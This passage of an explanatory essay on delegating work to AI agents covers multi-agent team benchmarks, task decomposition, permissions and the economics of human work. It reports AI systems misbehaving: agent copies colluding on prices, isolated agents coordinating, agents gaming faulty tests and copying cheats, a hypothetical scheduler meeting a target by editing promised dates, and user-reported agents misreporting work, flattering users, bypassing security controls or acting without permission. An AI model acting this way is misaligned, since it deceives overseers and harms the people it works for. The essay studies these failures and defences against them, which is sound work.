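| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
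| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. A single agent had to do this in sequence and tended to run out of budget before it had looked widely enough. In the crafting game, a lone agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team assigned one member to the recipe, which anyone could look up instantly, and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and the members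 used their budget discussing the work.

Across all six benchmarks, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average. Teams that communicated took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns. Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' logs that errors grew 17-fold in independent teams, compared with about fourfold where an orchestrator checked the work. Those figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

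Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. In the two software benchmarks, 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark fitted that rule. The statistical support is thin, because the term they used to calculate the threshold was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the data coming from only six benchmarks. If the rule holds, teams of agents lose their advantage on any given task as models improve, and all nine models in the study are now old.

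Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about specialists. Kim and colleagues gave the team the same total token budget as the lone agent, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each member had few tokens to use. According to Anthropic's guide, teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. Team members also mostly differed only in their instructions. In 13 further trials that mixed stronger and weaker models, teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the strong model. Debating teams scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. None of these trials included a model with deep training in one subject.

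Anthropic's guide supports the same conclusion, though it draws more on the company's own products and customers than on measured trials. Some customers spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then found that better instructions for one agent gave equivalent results. In one experiment, Anthropic split software development among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the four used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Each handover lost some of the reasons behind earlier decisions. The guide recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, and that developers divide work only where the parts need different information. This is a problem for Drexler's design system, which separates the stages of a single job so that people can see what passes between them, but loses context by doing so.

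The guide makes an exception for checking. A separate agent does this job well because it needs only the finished product and the criteria, not the history of the work. It typically fails by declaring success after one or two tests pass. Splitting work between agents also helps when one agent has about 20 or more tools and starts to pick the wrong one, though software that finds the right tool on demand can also help.

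More recent models have made larger teams worth trying. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The group, which used the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned piece of code, without any contact, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw but had only 12 finds in common. The agents in the group built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, although they all began with the same training and instructions.

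Assigning specialities in advance had less effect. The same researchers had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Some groups had set roles such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing, and others had an agent as chief executive, but these instructions made little difference and every game was bad. In another test, four agents discussed a choice such as whom to hire. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held a private fact that supported the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other Claude models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Dividing knowledge among specialists can therefore lead to worse decisions even when every specialist is competent, because the group may never use what only one member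 knows.

### General designers and specialist helpers

Protein design seems well suited to specialised training. Proteins are chains of chemical units called amino acids, whose order determines the shape the chain folds into. Biologists have relied on separate models for designing shapes, proposing sequences and predicting folds, each with its own form of input. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model OpenAI had built on protein data.

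In November 2026 the company described a different approach in *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Researchers gave GPT-6.2, a general model, the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. The model designed shapes by reasoning and writing code. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then proposed amino-acid sequences for those shapes, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), the laboratory Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. More than half of the successes were for one target, and another had only one.

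The specialised models still had some advantages. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing shapes, reported higher success rates, although OpenAI cautions that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs first and on what they count as binding. In computer tests, GPT-6.2's designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's. On a set of 30 design problems, 43.7 per cent of a newer internal model's designs met the criteria, against 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. The general models were still clearly weak at predicting a protein's complete structure.

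Drexler had pictured broad ability growing out of many narrow systems. Here the broad system did the creative part, and narrow ones filled in the sequences and screened the results. That arrangement may not last either, because in a second experiment the general model generated the sequences itself, and 75 of its 88 designs for one target bound. One reason to keep specialised models in such work is to check the designs, since a model with different training is less likely to make the same mistake as the designer. The most independent check was the laboratory test of whether the protein attached.

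OpenAI says general models are gaining ground because specialised models take considerable expertise to use and coordinate, and often need new software or training before they can accept a new kind of information. Researchers could redirect GPT-6.2 from one task to another by changing the prompt. This flexibility also makes its scope hard to limit, because anyone else who can change the prompt can redirect it too.

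### Does a collection stay a collection?

Drexler counted on variety among services to keep them from acting as one, and in 2023 he still thought developers could create enough of it in language models through training and prompts. But copies of one model start out very similar. When Anthropic's researchers had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a simulated market, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and even without one they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The agents colluded without a common goal, since each was instructed to maximise its own profit.

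*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with one another.

Habits can also spread through a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which agents earn a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Each agent was told not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An honest agent either failed the test or reported it.

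Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

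Some agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment an AI reviewer read the code and approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", also cheated. For accepted cheats, adding a line explaining that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy. They may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label matters. A cheat also gives them a method that passes a test no honest program can pass, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats too. Neither explanation requires the agents to share a purpose.

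Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the code was labelled. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share of cheats to 12 per cent. In smaller teams, a warning worked far better before the system had accepted a cheat. After it had accepted one, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning.

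These figures come from one kind of task, with a test that the agents could not pass honestly and, in most experiments, a cheat that Vaid had planted. They are still evidence that developers can't assume a component tested alone will behave the same way in a group. The model and the rule against cheating stayed the same, but the agents' behaviour changed with the contents of a shared file.

Cheating depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That gives some support to Drexler's advice to mix systems with different training, though in another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Using fresh copies also reduced cheating. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of new problems, compared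 with 32 per cent for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Drexler's distinction between competence and continued learning is useful here because an agent that starts each job afresh carries fewer bad habits into it.

Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to warn the others before code is accepted and get an acceptance reversed afterwards. Cutting the agents off from one another would be a stronger measure, but it would also stop them building on each other's work. Anthropic's 45 agents used a forum in their search for security flaws, and cheats could spread through it as easily as discoveries.

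## How does a person's goal become a set of machine tasks?

Suppose a warehouse manager types "reduce late deliveries from this warehouse" into an orchestrator. The systems it calls on may be copies of one general model or programs with specialised training. Either way, turning her goal into tasks that a machine can carry out and a person can judge takes seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
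|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | A wish and what the person knows | A specification | It omits a limit that seemed too obvious to mention |
| Splitting it | The specification | Smaller tasks, in order | Every piece succeeds and the whole fails |
| Choosing an executor | A task and its characteristics | A system or person with a brief | The executor lacks the skill or the background |
| Granting permissions | What the task requires | Access to certain data and actions | Wide access allows harm, and narrow access stalls the work |
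| Setting success tests | The task and the goal behind it | A check that the result passes or fails | The result passes and the goal is missed |
| Reporting back | The finished work | A result with evidence | The report describes work that never happened |
| Accepting or redoing | The result, the evidence and the test | A closed task, a correction or a new goal | The person approves something they would have rejected |

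People usually go through these steps more than once. The manager will probably restate her goal after seeing the first results, as the woman in Leeds did when the itinerary missed dinner.

### Why no instruction is complete

The manager's message states a vague aim but no limits, permissions or test of success. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do digital work, also includes the available resources in a task statement. A late delivery could be one that arrives after the date the website promised or after the date the customer needed it. Suppose the orchestrator asks her some questions, and together they arrive at a better version: by the end of June, the warehouse should cut the share of orders that arrive after the promised date from 12 per cent to 6 per cent, and spend no more than £2,000 a month doing it.

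Asking more questions would improve the description of a person's goal but never complete it, for reasons that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) took from economics in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. The ideal way to hire someone would be a "complete contingent contract", an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall well short of this because the parties cannot foresee everything, and writing terms for what they do foresee may cost more than it is worth. Some things that matter are also hard to describe precisely or prove to a court, and people leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

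Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that the same reasons apply to a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour. They concluded that errors in such rules are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

When one person gives another a task, law, shared norms and common sense supply much of what the instructions leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used the example of a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk round the vase. Courts read implied terms into contracts, custom determines what counts as careless, and workers expect to lose money, reputation or self-respect if they ignore those terms or customs.

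To get the same help, a machine must be able to predict what the people around it would condemn in a given situation, and it must count that predicted condemnation against an action when choosing what to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought it hopeless to build in a fixed set of values, because the right answer depends on the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody minds if the vase breaks, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

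Language models, which learn from the kind of writing Drexler proposed for his approval models, have made prediction much easier since 2018. Getting machines to act on those predictions is harder. People obey implied terms partly because they can be punished for breaking them, and *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that punishment is of little use against an agent that exists for one task and then disappears. In the experiments of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents that negotiated and carried out contracts left out contingencies that ordinary language would have let them include, and broke agreements when it was convenient. Training and software limits therefore have to replace much of the role that penalties play for people.

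In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents perform when parts of an instruction are unclear or missing. They wrote one full and six defective versions of the instructions for each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting access rights on folders. Five models ran every version three times in each of four software set-ups, or 20,160 runs in all. With full instructions, the agents completed the task within its limits 76.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 12.5 per cent without a stated goal and 19.4 per cent without background such as which source to use. Without the stated limits, they finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks but broke a limit every time they finished.

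That last figure partly reflects the design of the test, since a person who had never heard of a rule would often break it too. But missing limits are still dangerous, because an agent with no clear goal often gets stuck or asks a question, whereas an agent that has not been told about a limit has no reason to do either. Huang and colleagues estimated that complete answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised success by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only 3 where the limits were missing. The manager therefore cannot count on the orchestrator's questions to uncover a limit she forgot. She did forget one, since nothing in her specification prevents a system from changing the promised dates.

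### Where to divide the job

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a formal framework for the rest of the chain. It treats delegation as handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. Its rule for splitting tasks is "contract-first decomposition", under which a delegator should hand over a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the delegator splits the task again until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test. The delegator therefore has to decide how to check the work while splitting it.

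"Find out why deliveries are late" is a poor task because the manager could not tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one. A better task is to report how many hours each late order spent in picking, packing, waiting for the lorry and travelling. The four figures must add up to the order's total time, and anyone can check a sample against the scanner records.

Some work never becomes checkable in this way, however finely the delegator splits it. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where a person has to keep reacting to drafts. Anthropic found that splitting also loses context, so it matters where a job is split. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find good places to split. It represents a job as a set of steps, with a line wherever a later step depends on an earlier one. If removing a single line would leave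 two separate pieces, that line is a "bridge", and a job split there needs only one connection between the two workers.

Yuan and colleagues built a system that hands work to a helper only where it predicts a bridge, and tested it with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a set of everyday assignments, the system scored 71.8, against 53.6 for one agent working alone. On command-line tasks, where the steps are tightly connected, it scored 75.5, against 76.7 for the single agent, while three other methods of dividing the work scored between 67 and 72. However, the places where a job is easy to divide may not be the places where it is easy to check, so a delegator may have to accept a harder division to make checking easier, or the reverse.

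An orchestrator also does better if it does not plan everything at the start. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) compares two versions of a research system, one that divides a question immediately and one that waits for early results before dividing the rest. Waiting gave more accurate answers with less coordination. In the warehouse, a plan to speed up picking won't help if the delays happen on the road, so the orchestrator needs to find out where they happen before it plans the rest of the work.

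Mistakes early in a chain of tasks are serious because later tasks build on them. If a program counts late orders by dispatch date instead of delivery date, every later task will solve the wrong problem. In 750 runs with Claude models, *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far an error of meaning spreads if nothing catches it. The measure rose from 0.93 in three-step chains to 4.67 in seven-step chains.

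### Who does each task, and with what access

Tomašev and colleagues describe a task by eleven characteristics, including its complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, required resources, constraints and subjectivity. The other four are criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result), reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects) and contextuality (how much background the executor needs, some of which may be sensitive).

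These characteristics guide the choice of executor. A delegator can give an easily checked task to a system it has no reason to trust, but a task that is hard to check needs a trusted executor or extensive supervision. A task that requires a lot of private background should stay with the delegator or an executor that already has that background. For short, routine, low-risk work, the delegator should skip negotiating and checking, which would take more effort than the task justifies.

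Tomašev and colleagues propose a market to match tasks with executors, in which delegators advertise tasks and agents or people bid for them. The winning bid becomes a contract that fixes the checks, the reporting schedule, the penalties for failure and the compensation if the delegator cancels. Current products such as Claude Code and Codex are simpler. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a main agent creates its own helpers and assigns them the pieces. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), one model splits the task without knowing which workers are available, and a second component chooses the workers.

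Permissions should also depend on the task. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing access for routine work that people can undo. For high-stakes work, access would last only as long as the task and require human approval where appropriate. An executor that passes on part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part needs. The orchestrator in the warehouse may need customers' addresses, for example, but the program that adds up the hours does not.

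Withholding access from an agent works when its task does not need that access, as with the bank card in Leeds. For tasks that do need it, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a scheme in which a separate program checks a proof that each action respects the agreed limits before the action goes ahead. The guarantee holds even for malicious agents, but it covers only the limits written into the contract.

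The framework also has a rule for escalation, which means passing a decision back to a person. When a task fails, the delegator can give it to another executor if the effects are reversible, but the system must stop or call a human if they are serious and irreversible.

A small study suggests that people want more control when an agent's action cannot be undone or is visible to others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with an AI agent called OpenClaw. When the agent emailed a professor, the students' trust was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, and their wish to approve the action first was highest, at 4.65. Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes but did not cause the same reaction. Students were often unhappy when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated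 the result a success. Because only one task involved sending an email, the study cannot show whether students minded that the action was irreversible or that someone else would see it.

### The warehouse job in full

The manager's goal might turn into the following tasks.

| Task | Executor and permissions | Success test |
|---|---|---|
| Count the late orders | Database program that can read order and delivery records | 50 randomly chosen orders match the carrier's own records |
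| Break down the delays | Analysis agent that can read warehouse timestamps | The hours for each stage add up to the total for every order |
| Propose remedies | Planning agent with a copy of past data and no access to live systems | In a simulation of a month it has not seen, each remedy halves late orders for under £2,000 |
| Write to the carrier or staff | Writing agent that can draft but not send | The manager approves the text |
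| Try the chosen remedy for four weeks | Scheduling software that can change one loading bay and switch back | The share of late orders falls further there than at a similar bay |
| Watch for relapses | Monitoring program that can read records and send alerts | It catches late orders that a tester has planted in a copy of the data |

Suppose the breakdown shows that most late orders come in after three in the afternoon and miss the five o'clock lorry. The warehouse could pay for a second collection, ask packers to work later, or stop promising next-day delivery on afternoon orders. The planning agent can estimate what each option would cost and how many late deliveries it would prevent. But the choice also depends on how the manager weighs money against the packers' evenings and the customers' convenience, which she did not rank in her specification. The orchestrator must get her decision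 after the breakdown, when she has options to compare, and before any message goes to the carrier or the staff, because she could not take it back.

The software can meet the test in the trial row and still miss the goal. Imagine that the warehouse ships 1,000 orders a week and 120 arrive late, 90 of them by a single day. If the scheduling software can also edit the dates on the website, it can promise every delivery one day later. The late share then falls from 12 per cent to 3, below the target of 6, although no parcel arrives sooner. The manager might have chosen these more honest dates herself, and customers might have thanked her for them, but the software would report a success without her having made that choice.

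She can block this route by denying the software access to the dates and also measuring the time from order to delivery. Extra measures do not solve the problem completely, however. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom on jobs in which some parts are easy to measure and others are not. A strong reward for the measurable part pulls effort away from the rest. For example, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Rewarding the measurable part less can therefore be better. A warehouse that pushes hard on speed may start to ship more broken or wrong items, so the manager should treat the late share as one piece of evidence among several.

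### How responsibility passes down the chain

When the orchestrator gives the breakdown to an analysis agent, the manager has no agreement with that agent and may not know it exists. Tomašev and colleagues describe the general case as a chain in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. B has to check C's work, and then gives A its own result along with a signed record of C's. A checks B's work and confirms that B verified C's. If C's mistake costs A money, A holds B responsible, and B has to recover the loss from C.

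In a long chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can spread because each agent carries out a request that looks acceptable without questioning it. To stop this, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the person for fresh authority.

An orchestrator has no money or career to lose, so holding it responsible does little by itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that executors put down a deposit that they lose if the work fails. This deters carelessness only if a person or company supplies the deposit and controls the agent. Each agent in the chain therefore needs an identifiable owner, or responsibility will in practice return to the manager.

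### Failures that users report

Every check further up the chain depends on the reports that come back. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a language model to find and classify descriptions of such failures. The model found 6,623 descriptions in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

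| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on long after progress has stopped |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting a change to a file that never changed |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Taking a drastic step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Agreeing with the user against the evidence |
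| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing other customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Closing support requests early to improve a score |

The largest group of failures concerns when to stop, which suggests that a task needs a rule for when the executor should give up as well as a test of success. Over the 18 months, the share of failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent, while the share of stopping and resource failures grew. One explanation Mittal and colleagues offer is that models have become better at following instructions, so users give them longer jobs.

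These shares reflect what people complain about on forums used mostly by programmers, not how often each failure happens. To estimate that, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users. Asked for an example from memory, only 36 described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read scenarios illustrating five categories, and each of the 23 categories was familiar from experience to at least one participant. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, for example, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it recognised it.

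Participants rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, including bypassing security controls, taking major steps without permission and reporting work that the agent had not done. The ranking rests on only 14 to 17 ratings per category, some from people who had never experienced the failure. Even so, it gives the manager a reason to ask for evidence such as delivery scans and not accept an agent's summary alone. Better instructions were the remedy participants proposed most often, making up 36 per cent of the longer-term changes they described. They tended to respond to failures of autonomy by changing the agent's permissions, and to misrepresentation by checking the work themselves.

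### Accepting the work or sending it back

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, looked at how experienced people handle the whole cycle. They watched 19 software developers work with AI agents for about 40 minutes on projects of their own, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. They started from the stages in Sheridan's account of human supervision and ended up with seven:

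1. *Plan.* The developer sets the goal, limits and success criteria, often with an agent's help. The plan is in ordinary language, so it also serves as the instruction.
2. *Monitor.* The developer watches the agent work and may send it further messages.
3. *Wait.* The developer does something else. One participant watched YouTube.
4. *Review.* The developer compares the result with what they wanted.
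5. *Teach.* The developer tells the agent what to correct, and it goes back to work.
6. *Manual fix.* The developer makes the correction personally, usually because explaining it would take longer.
7. *Update assets.* The developer adds what they have learned to standing instructions that guide later tasks.

Showing the participants Sheridan's stages before they drew may have influenced their diagrams, and short sessions cannot capture projects that last for weeks. Park and colleagues therefore also applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads containing 12,912 comments. In the first 30 threads they marked 1,114 relevant passages, of which 366 were about review, 230 about updating assets and 204 about planning, but only 73 about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes. They had picked threads with a lot of discussion of supervision, so the counts reflect what developers discuss, which may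 differ from how they spend their time.

Developers in these threads said that careful planning reduced later corrections, though Park and colleagues did not measure whether it did. Some had an agent interview them until it had no questions left, and some listed what the agent must not touch. One advised writing a one-line definition of "done" before the agent starts, such as "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". Several still found gaps at review that planning had not revealed. Repeated correction could make matters worse, because over a long session an agent began to build on its own earlier assumptions.

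If the warehouse manager finds at review that the software has moved the promised dates, she can have them restored and run the trial again. She can also add a rule to the orchestrator's standing instructions that no system may change a promised date without her approval, so that the next specification includes the limit she forgot.

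## Which decisions are worth keeping in human hands?

The only decision the warehouse manager kept was whether to pay for a second collection, ask the packers to work later or promise slower delivery. Dividing work by ability, as Fitts's list does, would give that decision to software as soon as software made it better than she did. Economists have looked for reasons to involve people even then. One is that a machine's time may be worth more on some other job. Another is that predicting the results of a choice is different from knowing what those results are worth.

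### When the machine is better at both jobs

Suppose an architects' office can use one machine for eight hours a day and employs one assistant. Each can spend an hour on drawings or letters.

| | Drawings in an hour | Letters in an hour | Drawings lost for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 40 | 1/4 |
| Assistant | 1 | 20 | 1/20 |

The office has 80 letters to answer each day and can sell every drawing for £10. If the machine does everything, it spends two hours on the letters and makes 60 drawings in the other six. If the assistant answers the letters, which takes her four hours, the machine makes 80 drawings. The 20 extra drawings sell for £200, so the office gains by employing her at any wage below £50 an hour. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in letters, because she gives up less than the machine does to answer one.

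The British economist David Ricardo gave the classic example of gains from specialisation in his chapter *On Foreign Trade* (1817). Portugal needed fewer workers than England to make both cloth (90 against 100) and wine (80 against 120), yet it did better by making wine and buying English cloth. Ricardo added that this depended on investors' reluctance to send their money abroad. Otherwise, investors and their customers would gain by moving the English capital and workers to Portugal and making both goods there. No such reluctance protects a human assistant, because an employer can easily spend her wages on another machine.

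The value of her work therefore depends on machine time being scarce. Each hour she spends on letters saves half an hour of machine time, so her hour is worth half as much as a machine-hour. While the machine produces £100 of drawings an hour, her hour is worth £50. If the office could rent a second machine for £1 an hour, her hour would be worth 50p.

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay on the blog Noahpinion, that people may keep well-paid work if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. He reposted the essay in 2026 with a note that most readers had wrongly taken it for a promise. Computing power could be such a limit, but energy and land could not, because people need them too. Horses, for example, lost their place in cities partly because stables took up land that had become more valuable for other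 uses. Smith therefore favours some legal restriction on data centres. He also argues that comparative advantage would still matter with any amount of computing power, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for that power. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a post about the same line of argument, replies that comparative advantage implies people will have some useful work, but doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

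In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Luis Garicano (2025) models when machine time stops being scarce. An AI solves a fraction *z* of the problems it attempts, each worth 1 when solved. Turning a messy need into a task the AI can attempt costs *C*, which covers specifying the job, supplying data and checking the result. While *C* is below *z*, firms keep creating tasks until the machines are busy, and machine time earns *z* − *C*. With *z* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.3, it earns 0.5. If *C* rises to 0.8, nobody creates new tasks, the machines run out of work and their time becomes free. An AI that needs no human help then takes the work of everyone who knows less than it does. But if every task still needs a person, because of liability or a physical act, all the income goes to people.

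Garicano uses *C* to mean the steps that turned the manager's complaint about late deliveries into checkable tasks. In his model, making those steps cheaper protects human work because it keeps the machines in use.

### Pay when computing power can do everything

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, follows the argument to its limit. He assumes that people will learn how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without bound. In his model, the amount of any kind of work done, *X*, is the human labour *L* spent on it plus whatever the machines contribute:

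$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here *Q* is the computing power devoted to that work and *α* is the amount needed to replace one unit of human labour. A large *α* means that automating the job takes a lot of computing power, but it is always possible.

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must grow or become infinitely valuable for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which can stay the same size while the economy grows indefinitely. His possible examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, advancing science, keeping order and making decisions. For supplementary work, he suggests crafts, hospitality, literature and the work of judges.

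He concludes that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Machines can't leave some bottlenecks entirely to people indefinitely, as Ricardo's theory seems to suggest they could, because the number of people stays fixed while computing power grows. If the architects' office kept adding machines and only the assistant wrote letters, it would have more and more drawings that nobody had written to a client about, and would eventually have to put machines on letters too. Ricardo's result still holds in a weaker form, because a very large trading partner ends up making both goods and setting their relative price.

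People still earn money in this economy, because an hour of work is worth the computing power it saves. Workers in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than that, because at any higher wage it would be cheaper to automate the job. Wages therefore stop rising as the economy grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does at most about 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that computers might one day do 10⁵⁴ in total. Ten billion people would contribute 10²⁸, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. He writes that "we would not be missed" in this economy if half of all workers stopped working, whereas today's economy would collapse.

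This undercuts Smith's hope that pay would keep rising with demand for AI. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing power settles at a constant level no matter how rich society becomes.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before the machines arrived, because otherwise a group of them could set up a zone without AI, work as before and earn more. The argument assumes that only skill and computing power are scarce, so it is weaker if the zone must compete with the machines for land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of the paper, object that it compares full automation with none, whereas people today live with partial automation and could lose by going further. They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

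How quickly pay changes depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, workers move out of each task slowly as machines take it over. But if the limit is knowing how to automate, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when engineers automate the last task that only people with that skill could do.

Restrepo's most questionable assumption is that enough computing power can replace any human work. He applies it even to therapists, where he thinks a system that knew its patient perfectly and never tired would compensate for the lack of a human touch. Thompson and colleagues offer athletes as a counterexample, since spectators value a race because people run it, and no amount of computing power changes that. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour would keep a fixed share of income for ever if output multiplied cognitive and physical work together and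 machines could never do one essential physical task. That share equals the weight of physical work in the formula, so a weight of 0.3 would give labour 30 per cent of income.

These models don't treat goal-setting as a specifically human job. Restrepo lists decision-making among the bottlenecks that machines will take over. But his formula takes what people value as fixed, so it leaves out the question of who decides what is valuable.

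### Forecasting results and valuing them

A bank's software may rate a card payment as probably genuine. To decide whether to approve it, the bank also has to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or pay a thief. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, call working out such values "judgement", and point out that it takes time and thought. They also discuss a scan that shows a mass in the liver with a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign. Whether to operate depends on how much an unnecessary operation or a missed cancer would harm the patient, which the scan does not show.

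*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the same economists, examines how better forecasts affect the value of judgement. Their model has a safe option and a risky one. Suppose the warehouse manager can stay with her present carrier, which is worth *S* whatever happens, or switch to a cheaper one. The new carrier is worth *R* if it copes with the winter rush and *r* if it fails, and the two outcomes are equally likely. With probability *e*, a forecasting program correctly predicts which will happen. Otherwise it gives her no information.

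*R* is only her first estimate. With probability *ρ*/2, switching has a hidden gain that adds *D* to *R*, such as an early finish that lets the packers collect their children from school. With the same probability, it has a hidden cost that subtracts *D*, such as a late collection that ruins their evenings. The two never occur together. If there is a hidden gain, she notices it with probability *λ*<sub>g</sub>, and if there is a hidden cost, she notices it with probability *λ*<sub>c</sub>.

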